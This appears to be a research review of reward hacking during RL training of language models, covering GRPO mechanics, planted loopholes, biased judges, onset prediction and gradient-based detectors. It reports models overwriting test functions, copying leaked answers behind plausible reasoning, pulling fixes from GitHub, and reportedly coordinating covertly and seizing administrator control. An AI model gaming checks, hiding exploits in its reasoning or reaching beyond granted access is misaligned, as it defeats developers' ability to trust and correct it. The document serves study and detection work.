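The exact numbers depend on the implementation. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which changes 2.65 and 0.38 to about 2.47 and 0.35. In every version, a rare success has a large effect, and a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail produces no update.

Supervised learning provides the right answer with every example, but GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a particular solution, a group of eight attempts will include it about 8% of the time.

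Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether the changes in training data during RL themselves contribute to forgetting. They collected the successful rollouts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them with supervised learning, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. On coding problems, one Llama model ended 12.4 percentage points below its best earlier success rates with the original order and 4.3 points below with shuffling.

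### A new exploit and a new solution look the same

Suppose one of eight attempts passes the tests, either because its program is correct or because it overwrote the tests. The passing attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 in both cases, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, make the same point about lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a model that only guesses will be right in about 4 of 16 rollouts, and each lucky guess gets the same advantage as a reasoned answer in the same group. They propose giving every success the same advantage, however rare success is. The change raised a small model's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%, but a lucky guess still gets the same advantage as a reasoned answer.

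If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the rollouts in a group succeed, the variance of the group's rewards is p(1 − p). The variance is zero before any rollouts succeed, highest when half do, and zero again once all do. A burst of variance therefore means that the model has found a way to earn the reward, which could be an exploit or the intended solution.

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded a small language model for using the word "silver". The variance of this hidden reward peaked within two steps of what they call liftoff. This timing is nearly guaranteed by definition, because they place liftoff where the word's frequency passes one half and stays there. They could plot the hidden reward separately only because they had planted it.

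### Translating the four statistics

| Statistic | Counterpart in reinforcement learning | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting event | The success rate on a prompt falls after the model has mastered it | Forgetting of correct answers |
| Loss trajectory | The reward on a prompt over time, or the loss on a stored rollout | Both, but not as a way to find exploits |
| Consistency score | Success on a prompt left out of training, averaged over many runs | Only a substitute, agreement among rollouts |
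| Gradient variance | How much gradients differ between rollouts, or between checkpoints for one stored rollout | No direct test known |

We know of no study that has tested any of these four measurements as a detector of reward exploitation, though the literature is growing quickly and one may exist.

**Forgetting events.** *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Toneva and colleagues' definition of a forgetting event. It counts a prompt as mastered when all its rollouts are right, and as regressed if a later group includes a wrong one. Of 1,275 checks on mastered prompts, 269 (21%) showed a regression. Sampling noise could produce a similar figure, since a model with a constant 97% success rate would make at least one mistake in 22% of groups of eight. Better evidence comes from an experiment that put mastered prompts back into training either immediately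 or after 5 to 40 steps. Longer delays led to a larger gap in retention, which noise alone would not explain.

Chance also matters when researchers compare single answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints from each of several GRPO runs. Depending on the model and benchmark, the model got 6.4% to 45.5% of the questions right at some checkpoint but wrong at the last. The highest figures were for GPQA, which has four options per question. A model that guessed at random at each checkpoint would appear to have forgotten about 65% of the GPQA questions.

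Shen and colleagues separate what a model gains from what it loses. Let m(q,t) be the probability of a right answer to question q at checkpoint t, and m*(q,t) the highest value so far. Averaged over questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\bar m(t)-\bar m(0)=\mathbb E\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,0)\big]-\mathbb E\big[m^*(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]$$

The net change in accuracy is the gain minus the loss that the model has not recovered. For one model trained on mathematics, a gain of 17.2 points and a loss of 9.6 points produced a net rise of 7.6 points.

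None of these studies separates exploits from honest solutions. Suppose a model used to solve a problem properly and now overwrites the tests. The reward is 1 throughout, so a developer who records only rewards sees no forgetting. Recording true correctness would show a forgetting event, but that requires a better grader than the one used in training. Shen and colleagues reduce forgetting by training again on earlier successes, which would also help preserve any exploit the verifier had accepted.

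Counts of forgetting from supervised learning are also a poor baseline for reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting of other tasks than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs.

**Loss trajectories.** The value of the GRPO objective is a poor measure of a model's ability. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so the objective is zero at the start of every update, apart from any penalty terms. A developer can instead plot the reward on each prompt, but reward rises whether the model is learning an exploit or a legitimate solution.

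In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how the model's behaviour on each prompt changed over 325 training runs, and used such records to predict when exploitation would become dominant. A detector had already labelled each rollout as correct, hacking or other, so the results do not show that an unlabelled trajectory is enough to tell these categories apart.

The other option is to store old rollouts and measure the current model's loss on them. Shen and colleagues did this in one of their supervised experiments. The loss on earlier rollouts levelled off and then rose slowly with the original order, but stayed lower when the order was shuffled. A low loss on an old rollout shows that the model could still write it, but not whether the solution was a shortcut.

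Computing consistency scores would take a lot of compute, because it requires training many models without a given prompt. The 325 runs for *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU hours, even though the models had at most 4 billion parameters. A loophole that many prompts share would also raise their scores, just as the colour red raised the score of a smudged 3.

Agreement among one model's rollouts is easier to measure, but the rollouts can agree on a wrong answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied training that uses agreement or confidence as the reward. Performance typically rose and then fell, and the method worked only when the model's initial confidence matched correctness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not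 that answer is correct.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question. On one question, it answered 0 even after working out the correct answer, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning. Training rewarded agreement among rollouts, so giving the same answer every time earned the full reward. Agreement may be more informative when training does not reward it.

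**Gradient variance.** A rollout's contribution to the update is its advantage multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in any group with both successes and failures, whether it has one success or four. Shen and colleagues use a variant without this division, in which the average is 0.11 with one success and 0.25 with four. The choice of variant can therefore change gradient variance even if the model's behaviour is the same.

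Agarwal and colleagues' VoG compares gradients for the same image at different checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the model's text changes between checkpoints, so VoG would need a stored rollout. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients differently and does not test their variance.

### When correctness falls as reward rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed verifier makes a model worse. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p now be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of hacks among accepted responses. The average reward is p, and the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Correctness falls while reward rises when

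$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses (p = 0.6) and 30% of those are hacks (q = 0.3), so 42% of all responses are correct. If p rises to 0.7 and q to 0.35, 45.5% are correct, even though hacks have become more common. If q rises to 0.45 instead, 38.5% are correct. The verifier's average reward is 0.7 after either change.

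To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues treat training as exact, continuous gradient ascent. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The first term, leakage, is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Rejected responses earn no reward, but they still affect which accepted responses gain most. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it grows with q because more common hacks have more influence on the update.

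A small simulation shows how much this matters. Two features describe the average response of each type. Correct responses are at (1, −1), hacks at (1, 1) and rejected responses at (0, m). The first feature separates accepted from rejected responses, and the second separates hacks from correct ones. At the start, leakage is −2(1 + m) and hack bias is 4q. Every run began with two thirds of responses accepted and hacks making up 30% of those:

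| Value of m | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness as reward rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | rises briefly, then falls |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | keeps rising |

When m is −1.5, moving away from the rejected responses increases the second feature and so takes the model towards the hacks, whereas when m is 0.5 it takes the model towards the correct responses. Runs with the same starting rate of hacking can therefore have opposite outcomes, depending on what the rejected responses look like. The starting rate still matters, since with m at −0.5, correctness kept rising when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses but fell throughout when they began as 50%.

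Experiments with language models also show that the starting rate is not enough to predict the outcome. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting model could begin hacking at very different times under different training settings. At Prime Intellect, the difficulty of the visible task changed how fast the hidden word spread.

### Error rates and repeatable errors

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simpler rule. Let J be the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative.

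An experiment by Moya and colleagues contradicts this rule. A model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying it earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. The verifier accepts every correct response in that mixture and three sevenths of the wrong ones, so J is about 0.57. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

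A likely explanation is that J treats all wrong answers alike, while this verifier always accepted one kind, which the model could learn to repeat. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that the damage depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), planted systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or made it collapse, and neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well.

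Natural errors may be less dangerous than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with code-testing suites that missed real bugs. As the rule based on J predicts, training did not amplify the accepted errors in any of three model families. But in one run, nearly half of the incorrectly given reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand.

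### Limits of the training record

Moya and colleagues also prove a version of the renaming argument, showing that the training record alone is not, in general, enough to tell whether the verifier is accepting hacks. A given verifier assigns the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so any alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both cases. This limit applies to all four translated statistics.

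The proof rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every possible task, but a detector can still work if it uses other knowledge, for example that a program should not edit its own tests. Developers can also check some accepted responses independently. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used correctness labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses to adjust the updates, and the model reached 95.2% correctness.

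## How reward exploitation develops over training runs

Researchers who plant a loophole know which rollouts exploit it, so they can track exploitation throughout training. Several groups have done this, mostly with small models. Their runs show how exploitation begins, how fast it spreads, and how much both depend on the training setup.

### A test function that the model can replace

Researchers built a training environment from medium and hard programming problems on the website LeetCode. A function called run_tests() checks each solution. The researchers deliberately included a flaw that lets the model replace this function by defining one with the same name in its code. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it.

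Before training, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, tried to replace the tests with its own in only 0.09% of its answers. Training used 256 rollouts per step, so at that rate it would try about once every four steps. With GRPO, the model found the loophole and was exploiting it regularly within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to test problems passed only the tests it had written itself. Another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers removed the flaw and trained the same model on the same problems, it hardly ever replaced the tests.

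In some runs, the share of answers that solved the problem and also replaced the tests fell towards the end, while the share that only replaced the tests kept rising. This is probably because a correct solution earns no extra reward once the model has replaced the tests, so training no longer maintains the ability to write one.

### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of access to the test function. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. Each model had five runs with different seeds, and exploitation developed in three phases.

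1. In about the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but still failed. The model wrote new tests with real checks, and its own solution did not pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the model mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. It seldom succeeded, because the problems were too hard for it.
3. After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, but now it replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon became the dominant behaviour.

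By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited the tests in 99.9% of its answers and Llama in 78.9%. Without access to the test function, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the test problems and Llama solved 1.9%. Copies trained without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8%, respectively.

Attempts to rewrite the tests fell during the second phase, so a developer counting them might have concluded that the problem was going away. But training had discouraged only the rewrites that did not work. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts even helped the model learn what kind of output would pass. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) also describes a precursor to visible exploitation, in which the model learns to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it.

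Not every model goes through all three phases. Qwen3-4B almost never tried to replace the tests at first, so it had no early burst of failed attempts to retreat from.

### Scarce honest reward

Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of reward for honest work. To test this, they first trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems and never returned to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did return to it. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to exploiting the tests. This second experiment is good causal evidence because it changed only the reinforcement of honest solutions and kept the loophole and the problems the same.

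Prime Intellect found a more complicated relationship in its experiments with a hidden reward for the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when a response had to pass every visible check to score at all, which the model almost never managed. This took 77 steps when the model could improve gradually on seven checks, and 47 steps when there was a single easy check that it passed from the start. Very easy tasks therefore also sped up exploitation, whereas easier problems prevented it in Phi-4-mini.

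The difference probably comes from how each loophole affects the reward. Replacing the tests earns the same full reward as solving the problem, so a model that can already solve the problem gains nothing by cheating. Using the word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the visible score, which is the only way left to increase the reward once that score reaches its maximum.

Adding a visible rule against words containing the letter "v", to block the exploit by ruling out "silver", also backfired. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule was hard to satisfy and the visible score stopped improving. The hidden word then spread more easily.

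### Judges with a planted bias

No program can check an essay or medical advice the way tests check code, so developers often have a language model score the answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. These judges are biased, for example toward long or flattering answers, and a model can learn to exploit these biases during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know the judge's exact bias.

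CHERRL uses two judges. The clean judge scores the answer against the rubric. The biased judge only checks whether the answer has a certain feature, and returns b = 1 if it does and 0 if not. The proxy reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\, b$$

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, a blessing or similar friendly phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions).

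They date the onset of exploitation with two measurements. G is the average difference between the proxy reward and the clean reward at a given step. M is the percentage of the highest-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature. After smoothing both over five steps, they define

$$\text{onset}=\min\{\,t:\ \tilde G(t)\ge\Delta\ \text{ and }\ \tilde M(t)\ge m\,\}$$

Suppose Δ is 0.10 and m is 20%. If the gap reaches 0.10 at step 200 and the percentage reaches 20% at step 210, the onset is step 210. To avoid depending on one arbitrary choice, the researchers tried three values of Δ (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of m (15% to 30%), and used the onset step that came up most often. Because the gap is α times the share of answers that earned the bonus, these values of Δ correspond to 16% to 24% of all answers. CHERRL's onset therefore comes well before the feature appears in most answers.

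| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | friendly phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

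The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the feature was associated with good answers before exploitation began. An answer counted as good if its clean score was above 0.5. If a feature appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of the others, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

Features with a lower ratio generally took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues reason that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces both, whereas the low scores of bad answers work against a feature that mostly accompanies them. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is about −0.83, but it is based on only six settings. The ratio cannot provide early warning of an unknown exploit, because computing it requires both the rewarded feature and the clean score.

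Two of the eight settings showed no exploitation: the friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were so rare in the model's answers that the model would have needed many more training steps to find them. If no exploitation has appeared by the end of a run, the run may therefore just have been too short.

How fast exploitation grows after onset probably depends on how well the model can already produce the exploited feature. In five of the six settings, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps, but the fixed format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing α between 0.3 and 1.0 made almost no difference to how fast the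 format spread, which also suggests that the model's ability to produce it was the limit.

### A gap that ordinary training does not record

The gap between proxy and clean reward shows exploitation clearly, but Wang and colleagues can calculate it only because they add the bonus themselves and record it separately. In ordinary training, the judge's score is a single number that combines the true quality of the answer, the effect of all the judge's biases, and noise:

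$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

If the average score rises by 0.1, the answers may have improved by 0.1, the model may have found a bias in the judge that adds 0.1, or quality may have fallen by 0.1 while exploitation added 0.2. The log is the same in all three cases. A developer who had a judge without the bias could estimate the exploitation by subtracting that judge's score from the original, but would already have used that judge for training.

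Other judges can provide a partial substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trains against one judge and evaluates the result with a panel of three judges from different model families. The panel exposes weaknesses specific to the training judge, but not those that all the judges share.

Evaluators may often share weaknesses. In CHERRL, the model that learned to praise its own answers on VerInstruct scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while a model trained without a bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard evaluator rewarded the same patterns. For programming problems, a developer can keep a second set of tests out of training, which is a more independent check.

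### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the onset before starting a run. Most of their 325 runs used a version of the LeetCode environment with the replaceable test function. In the others, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and a model could earn the full reward by writing code that only returned the expected answers to those examples. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in the size of the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and other settings. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole:

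$$t_{50}=\min\{\,t: H_t\ge 0.5\,\}$$

where H is the share of exploiting rollouts. Answers that solve the problem count as exploitation too if they replace the tests with weaker ones.

SimHack simulates training runs without training a language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, exploits the loophole, or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them with a rule fitted to real runs. Success on one problem can change the probabilities for others, because a trick that works once often works elsewhere. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets of exploitation.

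The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on eight new recipes for Qwen3-4B, with ten real runs of each. Its predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual medians was 0.85. For one recipe, the error was exactly zero, probably because no run reached the 50% mark and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is about 12.9%.

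As a comparison, they also used five of the real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of the other five. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that put the easily exploited problems last. Runs of the same recipe therefore varied so much that five of them gave only a rough idea of the typical onset. Chance can also change the outcome entirely. *hacktrace* (2026) lists nine runs that differed only in their seeds. Seven ended with a model that passed at least 90% of the visible tests but only 1.7% of the full ones, and in the other two, training collapsed and the model passed nothing.

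SimHack can help choose a training recipe. Deng and colleagues used it to select four ways of ordering the problems, and in real runs exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. One of those standard orders, starting with the easiest problems, led to early exploitation. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest successes become rare when all the hard problems come late, which fits Wu and Tang's results. Exploitation also began earlier with more rollouts per problem, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But SimHack depends on labelled rollouts, so it can only predict the spread of a known exploit.

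### Why the initial rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploits the loophole more often before training sometimes takes much longer to reach the onset than one that exploits it less. Prime Intellect, by contrast, found that the initial frequency of a rewarded word was a good predictor of how fast it spread.

A simple model can explain both results. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of the exploit by a constant factor r. If the initial probability is p₀, the exploit reaches half of the rollouts after

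$$t_{50}=\frac{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}{\ln r}$$

steps. The next table compares this formula, with r = 1.25, to Prime Intellect's results for five words in stories about an ancient forest:

| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps predicted by the formula | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 19 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 24 | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 26 | 45 |
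| Tuesday | 0.16% | 29 | more than 100 |

The formula fits the two more common words but predicts too early an onset for the rare ones. With batches of 128, a word with a frequency below about 0.8% occurs less than once per batch on average, so many batches contain no examples to reinforce. The rare words' frequencies are also uncertain, since they correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. Rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, as "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100 and was still spreading.

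Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and training settings fixed, so the initial frequency mattered most. Changing the model or the settings can also change the growth rate, r. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts reaches half of them in 31 steps if r = 1.25, while one that starts at 1% takes 94 steps if r = 1.05. The initial frequency therefore helps predict which exploit will spread sooner only when their growth rates are similar.

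### Higher scores from meaningless rewards

Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's score without teaching it the task, even when the grader has no loophole. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards that did not favor right answers. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 percentage points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding right answers. The random and wrong-answer rewards mostly did not help Llama and OLMo models.

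Shao and colleagues concluded that training brought out abilities the model already had. GRPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of a token, and they argue that this limit favours what the model already does often, even if the rewards are random. For example, the model already wrote its reasoning as code in 65% of answers, and this rose to over 90% with training.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed another explanation: the benchmark had been in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but it did so for none of the questions in a benchmark released after the model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the pretraining data, only correct rewards gave consistent improvement.

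The completion test shows that the model had memorized many of the questions, but it doesn't show that memorized answers caused the improvement. The result on new arithmetic problems is stronger evidence, though these problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. The two explanations are compatible, since a recalled solution is one of the things a model may already tend to produce.

The curves look quite different from those of reward exploitation. If a coin flip decides each reward, the average reward stays flat during training while the benchmark score climbs. A developer who saw only the benchmark would think the model was learning mathematics. To check, the developer would need new problems, because more questions from the same contaminated benchmark would show the same rise.

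### Reports from production training

AI companies have published several accounts of exploitation in their own training, but few of the training curves. The most detailed accounts come from the Qwen team at Alibaba. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training an 80-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs from GitHub. The correction for each bug was already online, so the team removed later versions of the code and the links to the correction. Later in training, the model found new ways to get the correction, such as reconnecting its copy of the code to GitHub. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the code with a tool for downloading it, and found by manual inspection that the exploits had effectively stopped.

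In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team compared a run that penalized suspicious behaviour with one that did not. Without the penalty, the share of solutions that passed the tests could keep rising while the share that passed without suspicious behaviour fell sharply late in training. At the end, averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| | Passed, nothing suspicious | Passed with suspicious behaviour | Total passed |
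|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Penalty | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the run without the penalty. But the same monitor both applied the penalty and measured the result, so any exploit it missed would count as an honest solution in both runs. The team tried to limit this by having a reviewing agent search for new exploits during training and adding any it found to the monitor.

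The team also measured how often rollouts with different behaviours passed. Attempts to tamper with the test system appeared in 8.3% of rollouts, but only 41% of those passed, compared with 60% of all rollouts. Looking up an existing solution was rarer, at 4.3%, but 72% of those rollouts passed. As with the failed rewrites in the study by Wu and Tang, the number of attempts at an exploit does not show whether training will favour it.

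*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar leak during an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The developers tracked it by counting commands such as "git log --all", which can reveal later versions of the code. Such a count is easy to compute and plot during training, but only after someone has identified the leak.

Exploitation can also spread without an obvious change in any metric. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributed its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers with such creatures. According to OpenAI, the habit developed gradually, unlike bugs that show up as a spike in a training metric. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7%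 of goblin mentions, and that the habit then spread to other modes. The bias resembles CHERRL's reward for particular words, except that nobody had planted it or was measuring it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a more serious case that went unnoticed for over two months. OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in July 2026. The survey also reports a joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over what people had asked for as training went on.

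Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour. Deng and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), write that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

These reports confirm that exploitation happens in large models, but they do not show whether it develops the same way as in small ones. The experiments with planted loopholes used models with at most 14 billion parameters, usually 4 billion or fewer, and trained them for a few hundred steps on one kind of task. Production runs use much larger models and many environments at once, each of which may have several unknown loopholes. We know of no company that has published step-by-step records of exploitation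 from repeated runs of a leading model, so we have no estimate of how much the start of exploitation varies between runs at that scale.

### Which shapes recur

The most common shape is an S-curve. Exploitation is rare at first, spreads quickly once training begins to reinforce it, and levels off when most rollouts use it. A legitimate new skill would follow the same curve in the constant-factor model. Still, the shape suggests that a developer who waits until an exploit is common will have little time left to act. With r = 1.25 in that model, an exploit takes about 21 steps to grow from 0.1% to 10% of rollouts, but only about 10 more to reach half.

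The reward also tends to keep rising or stay high while true performance stalls or falls. Researchers found this divergence with replaced tests, biased judges and leaked bug fixes, but in each case they needed a second measurement to see it.

The timing of exploitation is much less regular. In CHERRL, changing only the dataset and the rewarded feature moved the onset from step 68 to step 478, and two settings had no onset at all. The early burst of failed attempts appeared in the two models that tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but not in Qwen3-4B. Whether exploitation returned after that burst depended on how often the model could earn the reward without it. A developer therefore cannot use a fixed step number as a safe limit, or treat a fall in attempts as a sign that exploitation won't return.

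## Detectors built on gradients and weight updates

Researchers have recently begun to look for traces of exploitation in the gradients and weight changes that every training step produces, as well as in rewards. Two of the main studies use the same planted loophole.

### A problem number that gives away the answer

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted this loophole in Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with checked answers. They put the correct answer in front of each problem, where it looks like the problem's number. For example, a problem that asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf under certain rules starts with "48.", which is the correct answer. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by copying the number.

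The model's written reasoning may hide the exploit. On the bookshelf problem, the exploiting model gave a plausible argument that ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96.

To find out which answers depend on the number, the researchers replace it with a wrong one and run the model again. If the model is right with the correct number but fails with the wrong one, they label the original answer as exploitation. The table shows the accuracy of two copies of Qwen2.5-3B:

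| Model | Correct number | No number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the loophole | 75.2% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Trained without it | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |

The answer-swap test is good causal evidence because it changes only the number. But an answer may fail the test even if the model could have solved the problem without the loophole. The exploiting model solved 19.6% of the problems when given no number and only 1.3% when given a wrong one, so it apparently followed the wrong number on many problems it could solve. A developer can run the test only after finding the loophole, so it is more useful for checking detectors than for finding unknown exploits.

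### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* uses this test to evaluate GRIFT, a detector based on the gradient of each answer. The gradient shows how changing the weights would make that answer more likely. The hypothesis is that copying and solving produce gradients in different directions, even when the written reasoning looks similar. GRIFT has six steps.

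1. Collect a set of prompts and the model's answers, including the reasoning, from one checkpoint.
2. Choose the layers. For each layer, compare the hidden activity with that of the layer before it, and keep the five layers with the lowest cosine similarity. These are the layers that change the activity most.
3. Add an adapter to each chosen layer. An adapter is a pair of small matrices that adjusts what the layer does, with far fewer parameters than the layer itself. Keep the model's own weights fixed and compute the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the adapter parameters φ:

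$$\tilde g(x,y)=\nabla_\phi\Big[-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

4. Multiply this gradient by a fixed random matrix M. Such a random projection leaves only 1,024 numbers but roughly preserves the distances between gradients. Then scale the result to length 1, so that only its direction counts:

$$F(x,y)=\frac{M\tilde g(x,y)}{\lVert M\tilde g(x,y)\rVert}$$

5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that looks for two centres and assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one.
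6. Read the 16 answers closest to each centre and decide which cluster looks more honest. In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for a human expert and did not know what the loophole was.

Each answer then gets a score based on its squared distances to the honest centre, d_h, and to the exploiting centre, d_e:

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_e}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_e}}$$

An answer at a squared distance of 0.9 from the honest centre and 0.5 from the exploiting centre has a score of about 0.60. Any score above 0.5 means the answer is nearer to the exploiting centre.

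### Results on mathematics, code and logic

The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of flagged answers that deserve the flag, with recall R, the share of the answers the detector should find that it does find:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

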